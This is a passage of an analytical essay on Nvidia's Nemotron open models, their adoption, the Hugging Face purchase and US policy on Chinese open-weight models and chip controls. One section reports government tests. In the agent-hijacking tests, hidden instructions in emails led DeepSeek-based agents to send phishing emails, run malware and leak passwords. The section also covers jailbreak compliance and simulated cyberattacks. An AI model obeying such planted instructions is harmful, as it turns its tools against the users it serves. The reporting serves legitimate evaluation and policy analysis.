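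Nvidia's reasons for publishing models don't depend on Huang, but the amount it spends on them may. Nobody can show how many more chips Nvidia sells because of Nemotron. As a founder who had run the company for 33 years, Huang could fund it on instinct. An interim chief executive or a newly appointed successor will probably find the spending harder to defend.

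## Who builds on Nvidia's models?

Developers quickly adopted Nemotron 3 Super in the spring of 2026, and a British lab that had built on Alibaba's Qwen switched to it. But people download Qwen far more often, and one of the companies helping Nvidia with its next models had based its own model on a Chinese one. There is little evidence that developers in general prefer Nemotron to the Chinese models.

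### Downloads since March

Nvidia does best on the Relative Adoption Metric, which adjusts a model's downloads for its size and age. Lambert and Brand give Nemotron 3 Super a score of 17.0 after one week, 19.4 after two and 11.0 after 60 days. Qwen3.5-122B, which is in the same size class, scored 7.4, 4.9 and 6.7 at the same ages. Because the two models share a size class, the ratio of their scores at each age is also the ratio of their downloads. Nemotron had 2.3 times as many downloads as Qwen after one week, 3.9 times after two and 1.6 times after 60 days.

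That is a strong result for a model that scored six points below Qwen on the Intelligence Index. Some developers presumably wanted an American model, or a faster one. But part of the difference may come from automated downloads. Lambert and Brand warn that these may be especially common for models with unusual designs, particularly small ones, because engineers use such models to test software. Nemotron has an unusual design that mixes Mamba-2 and attention layers. Alibaba also released Qwen3.5 in many sizes. The smaller 35-billion-parameter version scored between 8 and 12 in a more crowded class, so many developers who wanted Qwen3.5 probably chose that version.

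Nvidia is far behind in total downloads. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026, and none of the 70 models is Nvidia's.

| Developer | Models among the 70 | Combined downloads | Most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 27 | 1,317 million | Qwen3-VL-2B, 207 million |
| Meta (Llama) | 16 | 537 million | Llama 3.1 8B, 152 million |
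| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | 2 | 106 million | gpt-oss-20b, 68 million |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 101 million | R1, 25 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 1 | 12 million | Kimi K2.5, 12 million |
| Nvidia (Nemotron) | 0 | – | – |

The list is somewhat unfair to Nemotron 3 Super, which had been out for only ten weeks. The list also counts some versions of a model separately, whereas the adoption metric adds them together. But the threshold in Nemotron's class was only 3.5 million downloads. Z.ai's GLM-5, a few weeks older and six times as large, had 7.9 million downloads of its 8-bit version alone.

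Later figures are scarcer. Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face on 16 September, with more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Likes show enthusiasm more than use, but these suggest that Nvidia's efforts had not reduced developers' interest in Qwen.

Lambert and Brand's figures for derivative models end in February 2026, and their figures for OpenRouter tokens end in January, too early to include Nemotron 3 Super. At that time, Qwen dominated the derivatives, and DeepSeek processed 31% of the tokens that went to the ten most-used open models. Even for later months, a count limited to ten models could miss Nemotron if its use were moderate or spread over several versions. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a public dashboard,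 launched in August, that updates download and derivative counts every day, which should fill at least those two gaps in the evidence.

### What Nvidia counts instead

Nvidia tends to cite how much it publishes. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) called Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Hugging Face had also found that Nvidia was the strongest contributor among the big technology companies. These releases help other developers, but Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and a company can publish 500 that hardly anyone uses.

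Nvidia's list of launch customers also doesn't measure how much those companies use its models. To show that Nemotron was winning customers from Chinese developers, Nvidia would need to publish how many tokens the companies process with Nemotron and which models they used before.

### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia has a closer relationship with the members of the Nemotron Coalition, which it announced on 16 March 2026. The eight founding members were:

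- **American:** Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab
- **European:** Mistral AI (France) and Black Forest Labs (Germany)
- **Indian:** Sarvam

Nvidia now lists four more members: the American companies Nous Research and Prime Intellect, France's H Company and South Korea's NAVER Cloud. Of the twelve members, seven are American, three are European and two are Asian.

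According to Nvidia, the members are building open frontier models together on DGX Cloud, its computing service. Mistral has the largest known role, since it was to develop the first base model jointly with Nvidia. In describing the coalition, Nvidia doesn't say what each of the other members contributes or who will own the results. Ownership matters less than it would for a closed model, because an open licence lets every member keep and modify the weights. Control over the training matters more, because whoever provides the computing can decide how large the next model is, which languages it learns and whether it is built.

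The coalition has produced little so far. Nvidia planned to build the next generation of Nemotron on the model it developed with Mistral. If it kept to that plan, the first model built this way will be Nemotron 4 Super, which is not out yet. It is unclear how much of Nemotron 4 Super is Mistral's work.

Members have also kept making their own models. Mistral released Mistral Small 4, a direct competitor to Nemotron 3 Super, the same month it joined. This is good for users, who get more than one alternative to Qwen. It also means the coalition has not yet pooled its members' efforts in the way Lambert thought open models near the frontier would require.

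Reflection AI, a member that Nvidia already backs, may lose its independence. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, mentions talks between the two companies about a takeover or a larger investment.

On this evidence, the effort is American with substantial foreign help. A European or Indian lab can influence the model and keep a copy, but Nvidia pays for the computing and releases the result under its own brand. "Western" is also a poor description, since Sarvam and NAVER are not Western companies. Mistral's contribution is the best reason to call the effort more than American, and Nemotron 4 will be the first real test of how much that contribution matters.

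### Jupiter-N: from Qwen to Nemotron

Locai Labs is the clearest case of a developer moving from a Chinese model to Nvidia's. Its previous model, L1-Large, was a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Its next, Jupiter-N, is a Welsh and British version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The author of Jupiter-N is George Drayson of Locai and University College London.

In the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson says he chose Nemotron because he believed it was the strongest fully open model of its size. He wanted a "sovereign" model, meaning one a country develops or adapts under its own oversight, and argues that public institutions will trust such a model more if they can check what went into it. He overstates Nemotron's openness a little, since Nvidia withheld some of the model's training data. But Alibaba released none of Qwen3's training data, so his reason for switching is sound.

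Drayson trained Jupiter-N on about 116,000 examples:

| Material | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 30,000 | 596 million |
| Nemotron's own answers and training chats | 25,260 | 69 million |
| Welsh laws, parliamentary proceedings and chats | 57,500 | 46 million |
| British customs and social norms | 1,410 | 1.4 million |
| Questions about the model's identity | 2,000 | 0.2 million |

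Half of the examples are Welsh, but they contain only 6% of the tokens because the command-line tasks are so long. Those tasks average about 20,000 tokens, and Drayson trained the model on sequences of 2,048. If the software cut the tasks off at that length instead of splitting them, most of their text was left out of training.

Drayson picked the command-line tasks from a set of 226,000 that Nvidia had published, and kept the ones Nemotron was least sure how to answer. For each task, the unmodified model wrote 32 tokens. At every step he took the probabilities *p* of the 20 likeliest tokens, rescaled so that they add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

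H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and about 3 when it gives all 20 equal probability. He averaged it over the 32 steps and kept the 30,000 tasks with the highest averages. The idea is that a model learns more from unfamiliar tasks than from tasks it can already do.

The data in the second row of the table is meant to preserve Nemotron's old skills. It combines Nvidia's training chats with new answers from the unmodified model. Anyone can generate new answers from Qwen, but only Alibaba has Qwen's original training chats. Nvidia's published data can therefore be useful even if, as Lambert expects, more companies only fine-tune.

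The training run was cheap. Drayson used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of parameters, the correction is the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The run took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, or 74 chip-hours. Even at $10 per chip-hour, that would cost $740, not counting data preparation and earlier experiments.

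| Test | Size | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh ARC-Easy (basic science) | 50 questions | 54% | 72% |
| Welsh MMLU-Lite (factual knowledge) | 400 questions | 56% | 61% |
| Terminal Bench 2 (medium tasks) | 55 tasks | 44% | 53% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 questions | 93.6% | 94.0% |

The model improved at Welsh and command-line work without getting worse at mathematics. But it gained 9 correct answers on one Welsh test, 21 on the other, and 5 command-line tasks, so chance could account for a good part of the improvement. Drayson acknowledges that results on the Welsh tests may vary a lot. He also notes that people have not yet reviewed the model's Welsh at length, and that it may do worse at informal Welsh because its human-translated texts are all legal or parliamentary.

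Jupiter-N, a model that Britain could call its own, still depends on Chinese models for some of its training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 translated the 20,000 Welsh chats, and Qwen3-235B wrote the answers about British customs. In trials on a small Nemotron model, fine-tuning on human translations of laws and debates raised the score on the Welsh knowledge test from 29% to 31%, while Qwen's translated chats took it to 37.5%. Drayson changed other settings between these trials, so the comparison is rough, but Jupiter-N seems to have learned much of its Welsh from Qwen.

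Drayson offers the method as a template for other countries, and many would need one because Nemotron 3 Super officially supports only seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. A Japanese company or a French or German ministry can use the model as it is. But the list covers only five of the European Union's 24 official languages, so a Polish or Dutch ministry would have to add its own first, which even a small team could afford at this price.

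Jupiter-N's weights and data are public, but there is no evidence yet of how many people use it. The project shows that a capable team had good reasons to prefer Nemotron to Qwen, at least for public-sector work where openness mattered more than benchmark scores.

### Western companies that chose Chinese models

Cursor, by contrast, built its coding model, Composer, on a large Chinese model, even though it is a founding member of Nvidia's coalition. When this became known in early 2026, Nvidia had not yet released Nemotron 3 Ultra and had no other recent model of that size. Coding is also where Nvidia's models have compared worst with Chinese ones, so Ultra's release alone gave Cursor little reason to switch.

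Hugging Face, which will soon be part of Nvidia if regulators agree, also turned to a Chinese model. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company used it to investigate a break-in to its systems by American models in July. This single job is weak evidence of which model Hugging Face would choose for everyday work. But Nemotron 3 Ultra was already available by then, and few companies know the range of open models better than Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained in August that American labs were building in silos.

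Locai prioritized knowing where its model came from, while a company that sells a coding tool mostly needs a model that writes good code. If that difference holds more widely, Nvidia should do best with governments and regulated businesses and worst with software start-ups, but two or three cases are too few to be confident of this.

### The Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia could reach far more developers by owning Hugging Face, the site where they find models. On 3 September it agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. The site has more than 18 million users, and Delangue, its chief executive, hopes for over 100 million within a few years.

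Nvidia's $12.9 billion price for Hugging Face is about 86 times the company's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition as neutrality concerns* (2026). Nvidia had been a minority investor since 2023. In late 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a further $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation. Less than a year later, Delangue approached Nvidia, according to Huang, who has also said that he would have preferred Hugging Face to stay independent but that there were other bidders.

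Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December. On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan. An investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden is also under way. 鲍 adds in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* ("Report: US Justice Department questions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face") that officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia still expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

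Huang's brief departure did not stop the deal. Nvidia announced on 23 November that the board had reinstated him as chief executive with immediate effect, although EconoTimes says he resumed the job on 1 December. His return removes the main reason for Lambert's prediction that money for Nvidia's open models would dry up.

Critics of Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face have mostly worried about the effect on rival chipmakers and cloud companies. The Register, a British technology site, urged regulators to block the deal and compared it to a carmaker buying both the main fuel distributor and the main school for mechanics, as relayed in 虎嗅网's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026) ("Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, with completion expected in 2027"). Nvidia could gain an advantage without banning anything, by subsidising computing for some projects or writing better instructions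 for its own chips than for AMD's.

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will support models "from every model builder", which would include Alibaba and DeepSeek. He also promised continued support for other companies' chips and clouds. Three of his four main promises appear in Nvidia's filing to investors, according to *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks corporate commitments. The fourth, that users will not need Nvidia's computing, comes only from Huang's own statements.

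Nvidia has little commercial reason to remove Chinese models from Hugging Face, since it wants them to run on its chips. Pressure from Washington is a more serious risk. Hugging Face already has to obey American law, so new ownership would not give the government more legal power over it. But Nvidia needs export licences and is under investigation, so it might give in to an informal request that an independent Hugging Face would have refused. Developers would then have to find new versions of Qwen on sites such as ModelScope.

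Nvidia could also favour Nemotron more subtly, by promoting it in search results or making it the default in examples and tools. This would raise Nemotron's downloads even if developers thought no better of it, and it would be hard to detect from outside. Most of the evidence about which open models people use comes from Hugging Face's own records, some of which it shared privately with researchers such as Lambert and Brand. Nvidia would own those records after the purchase, so data from other sources, such as OpenRouter's token counts and the models named in scientific papers, would become more important as a check.

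## Should governments fund Western open models or restrict Chinese ones?

Western governments had done little of either by December 2026. US public funding for open models was tiny compared with Nvidia's spending, and US law kept Chinese models out of defence and intelligence work but not out of ordinary businesses. The evidence supports modest public funding for fully open models and narrow limits on which models government agencies run, but not a general ban on Chinese models. Chip export controls probably affect Chinese developers more than either policy, and Nvidia has lobbied to relax them.

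### A public lab with 10,000 GPUs

When WIRED reported Nvidia's $26 billion plan in March 2026, Nathan Lambert said that the US government should fund open models too. In a July 2025 interview, he had already described public spending on computing power as cheap insurance against Chinese dominance of AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025).

Soon afterwards he launched the ATOM Project with a more specific proposal. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* recommends that the United States maintain at least one lab that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs, which would give American researchers a suite of leading base models to build on. China already had at least five labs releasing open models.

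According to It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?*, Lambert presented the project as a movement and said he was not raising money or starting an organisation. He had well-known supporters, including OpenAI chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue, but he did not have a lab or the money to build one.

Lambert says access to 10,000 GPUs would cost $100 million or more, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the technology news site Slashdot. Poolside's fundraising suggests the cost could be much higher. At the end of 2025 the company was trying to raise $2 billion for 40,000 GPUs, or about $500 million for every 10,000, although his figure and Poolside's may cover different periods.

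That many chips would be enough to train models like Nvidia's. If each sustained a quadrillion operations a second, 10,000 of them could pretrain Nemotron 3 Super in about two days and Nemotron 3 Ultra in about ten. Most of the chips' time would go to experiments and reinforcement learning. But the proposal dates from 2025, and by March 2026 Lambert himself thought competing properly cost billions.

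### What governments have paid for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models but did not propose a public lab to build them. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It offered indirect help, such as easier access to computing power for academics and start-ups and a campaign to get small businesses to adopt open models.

The clearest example of public spending followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, committed $75 million to help Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo, develop open models for scientists. Nvidia committed another $77 million. It describes the project, called OMAI, as part of the same push for American leadership as the Action Plan. Ai2 has pledged to offer the models to researchers at little or no cost.

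The NSF's share is less than Lambert's minimum for the chips alone, and Nvidia paid Poolside 80 times the NSF's share for a licence. Nvidia also supplies half of the programme's funding, so even the main American public programme for open models depends partly on Nvidia.

Switzerland comes closer to what Lambert had in mind. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model they trained on a public supercomputer. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. So a government can produce a respectable open model with its own machines, but Apertus never rivalled the best models from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

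### Does Nvidia's money make subsidy unnecessary?

The case for subsidy is weaker than it was in 2025 if the aim is only to give Americans a good open model to download, because companies have since paid for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Meta's Muse models and Amazon's Ergo. In October 2026 Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia had invested about $800 million, released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token.

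A public lab would also struggle to hire. Nvidia's fee to Poolside came to $55 million for each person who moved, and no government agency could pay close to that. If Lambert is right that the United States is short of talent rather than money, 10,000 GPUs would not solve the main problem.

But none of these companies has to keep releasing open models. Meta backed away from them once, and Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia showed how much could depend on one person. Public funding would offer some protection, though legislatures cut research budgets too.

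Public money would do the most good where companies have little reason to spend. Unlike Nvidia, a public project could release all its training data and make its models run well on other companies' chips. It could also pay to support languages that Nvidia leaves out, which Jupiter-N showed can be cheap. This would cost far less than trying to beat Kimi, but it would not produce a Western model as good as Kimi.

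Some members of Congress want the government to do more. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. Its recommendations begin with "Build the American Alternative". The committees found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model with the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, so that finding may already be out of date on performance, though probably not on price.

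### What governments have restricted

By mid-October 2026 the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The table lists the main American measures and some early measures by allies.

| Where | Legal instrument | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1532 | Use of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI by the Pentagon and its contractors | Law since December 2025 |
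| US | Same act, section 6604 | A similar rule for the intelligence agencies | Law since December 2025 |
| US | Senate defence bill for fiscal 2027, section 1651 | Pentagon use of models from ten named Chinese developers, and of models derived from them | Not law by mid-October 2026 |
| US | China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Use by any federal agency, including software built on the models | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
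| Italy | Order under data protection law | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | Issued January 2025 |
| Australia | Government security direction | DeepSeek's products on federal government devices | Issued February 2025 |
| South Korea | Measure by the privacy regulator | New downloads of DeepSeek's app | February to April 2025 |
| Czech Republic | Government decision | DeepSeek's products in public administration | Adopted July 2025 |

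The allied measures were mainly about DeepSeek's app and online service, not private copies of the weights.

Section 1532 is the main American restriction in force. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that contractors may not use the banned systems either. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research, testing or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

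It is less clear which models the section bans. Both summaries say it covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. But the legal definition of "covered artificial intelligence", which ETO AGORA reproduces, names only DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, and extends to companies that High Flyer supports or partly owns. Other developers come under a separate definition based partly on existing US government blacklists.

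Section 1651 would remove much of this doubt by naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and 01.AI. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed the defence bill by 15 October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed a separate version. The two chambers still had to agree on a text.

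The section would also cover any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one, including by fine-tuning or distillation. This could be a problem for Nvidia, because all five Chinese companies whose models generated training answers for Nemotron 3 Super are on the list. Nvidia could argue that it trained the parameters from scratch and that the Chinese answers were a small part of the training. It could not make that argument about the model it released to predict human preferences, which is a modified version of Qwen. Congress could therefore bar the Pentagon from using some of the American models it is trying to encourage.

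The China FIREWALL Act would affect the private sector more. Agencies would have to remove banned models from their systems and could not buy software that relies on them. An American company with a product built on Qwen could keep selling it to banks but not to the federal government. Zhou expects such rules to discourage the use of Chinese models even where they remain legal, because a supplier with both government and private customers may not want to maintain two versions.

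Companies also worried in the autumn that the Commerce Department would put Chinese developers on its Entity List for distilling American models, but the department had not done so by mid-October. The list restricts what Americans can sell to a company and doesn't stop them from downloading its models. For example, Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its GLM models.

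Nvidia has warned investors about a different limit, one on its own support for software built on Chinese open models. None of the measures in the table would impose it. Such a rule might stop Nvidia from helping Qwen run well on its graphics cards but still let Americans use it.

### What the government's tests found

The best evidence for restriction comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which evaluates Chinese models under the AI Action Plan. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

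The most important results for a government concern agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

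The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support the narrower conclusion that nobody should give these DeepSeek models access to an office's email. They are weak evidence about Chinese models in general, as CAISI's own later work shows.

In July 2026 CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. CAISI then generated new attacks automatically. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. A ban based on nationality would exclude GLM-5.2 but might allow an American model that is easier to hijack.

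In May 2026, CAISI (2026) also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in ability, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

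This is a weak reason for a ban, because customers can decide for themselves whether a cheaper model is good enough. DeepSeek had also become better value. In the 2025 tests, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model on price, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, so the fact that it published results favorable to DeepSeek makes its unfavorable findings more credible.

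The newest tests deal with hacking. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks. In ExploitBench, a model gets a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with one of 41 known flaws and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The other task is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average for ExploitBench.

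| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run its own code, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safety training did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so this is evidence of a threat to small, badly protected companies rather than to well-defended ones. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table does not show what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

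These results don't support a ban on government use, because such a ban would not stop criminals from using the models. An American open-weight model with the same skills would be just as useful to them. The tests also reveal little about whether an agency would be safer with Nemotron than with Qwen, because CAISI compared the Chinese models mainly with closed American ones.

### Why a wider ban would be hard to enforce

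The House committees warn that Chinese models could become another Huawei. Congress warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but American phone companies, many of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

The comparison with Huawei is fair about how a cheap product spreads. But replacing a model means changing a file and repeating the fine-tuning and testing, which is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. A Chinese model is also much harder for inspectors to find than a Huawei antenna, because it may be running on a private server under another name. The committees themselves found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

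The weights also cannot be recalled, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said after meeting Huang in July that he was not sure "this is a genie we can put back in the bottle" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026). A ban could still work against large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, and against cloud providers, but it would do little about individuals and small firms.

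Law-abiding start-ups would bear much of the cost of restricting Chinese models. At July 2026 prices, a million tasks cost about $40,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $210,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap closed American model. Nobody knows how many American start-ups depend on Chinese models, but they include successful companies such as Cursor.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. This fits CAISI's results, which differ a lot between models. An agency could require any model, Chinese or American, to pass a hijacking test before it handles email. But testing can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so a complete ban on Chinese models still makes sense for weapons and intelligence systems, where a single failure could be disastrous and the Pentagon can afford the alternatives.

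Closed American companies can also make distillation harder without a new law. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to step in. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, as the House committees believe, these defences could slow them more than a procurement ban would.

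### Chip export controls

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A developer in Beijing, for example, could train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to block China's indirect access to advanced chips. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves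 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment.

The immediate background was the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board was investigating Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, when he resigned. Her deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion.

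Supporters of controls see computing power as the main constraint on Chinese developers. In June more than 20 security experts and former officials asked Congress to put five export control provisions into the next defence act. Their letter, published in FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026), describes America's lead in AI as real but fragile. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said the November rule closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Senators have proposed going further by tracking chips after sale and pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits.

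The main argument against the controls is that they push Chinese developers towards Huawei, which gains customers and experience as a result. At the four-to-one ratio that DeepSeek's founder gave, a training run that needs 10,000 Nvidia chips would need about 40,000 from Huawei, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. Training would be slower and more expensive, but still possible.

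Supporters of the export controls can reply that China wanted to replace foreign technology long before the controls began, and would help Huawei whatever Washington did. On this view, selling Nvidia chips to Alibaba would speed up the next Qwen and only delay Huawei's rise. The two sides disagree partly about timing, since the controls weaken Chinese models now but may strengthen Chinese chips later.

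Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models after years of chip controls, but this is weak evidence against the controls if Chinese developers could rent or smuggle the chips they needed. Martindale reports that GPU rental prices in Asia fell after Washington closed smuggling routes, which suggests that Chinese customers had made up much of the demand. The November rule may provide a proper test of the controls. It won't affect models people have already downloaded, so any slowdown would first appear in the releases of 2027.

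American policy is also inconsistent. Earlier in the year, the government approved Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200. After the November rule, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. Chinese developers can more easily wait out controls that depend on the state of trade talks.

Nvidia loses little from the ban on direct sales to China while the chip shortage lasts. It worries that Huawei will have the Chinese market to itself once the shortage ends. The new licences could cost Nvidia more in the short run if they delay orders from South-East Asia. Huang's argument that Chinese developers should build on American technology may well be right, but it also serves Nvidia's interest in selling chips. Tighter controls would help Nemotron by slowing Qwen and DeepSeek, but Nvidia has lobbied for looser ones.

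## Does competition with China justify lighter rules for open weights?

Competition with China justifies lighter rules only for open-weight models that are no more dangerous than those already public. If anyone can already download a Chinese model with the same dangerous skills, publishing an American one adds little risk. But a model that is better at hacking than any public model adds risk no matter who releases it, and American developers would have to publish such models to get ahead of China. Nvidia's current models are far less capable than that, so lighter rules would make little difference to them.

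### The July letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations urged Washington on 24 July 2026 not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), is the best-known case against restricting open weights.

Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier. According to Fortune, the model rattled investors and led policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips under US export controls.

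Earlier in the summer, after a dispute over a security vulnerability, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought this made it reasonable to worry about restrictions on open models too.

The signatories don't mention China or Moonshot. On security, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and because modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

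The 25 signatories mostly use "sovereignty" to mean a customer's control over its own data and models. They also apply the word to the United States as a whole, although two of them, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, are European.

Willison was surprised that the letter supports distillation. The signatories call it a "widely used technique" and want targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the method. Nvidia has a direct interest in this because it trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on answers from Chinese models and gpt-oss.

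The signatories asked policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They didn't explain when a restriction would stop being premature, or say whether they would accept a limit on a model that could, for example, break into most company networks.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories of the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). On the day the letter was published, Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. According to Axios, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined.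 The letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model, so OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing.

Lawmakers gave Huang a mixed reception when he visited Washington on 28 July. The Straits Times reports that Democratic senator Mark Warner called his argument compelling, but fellow Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang would not testify in public. Neither remark was about the safety rules open models should have to meet.

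### The case for caution

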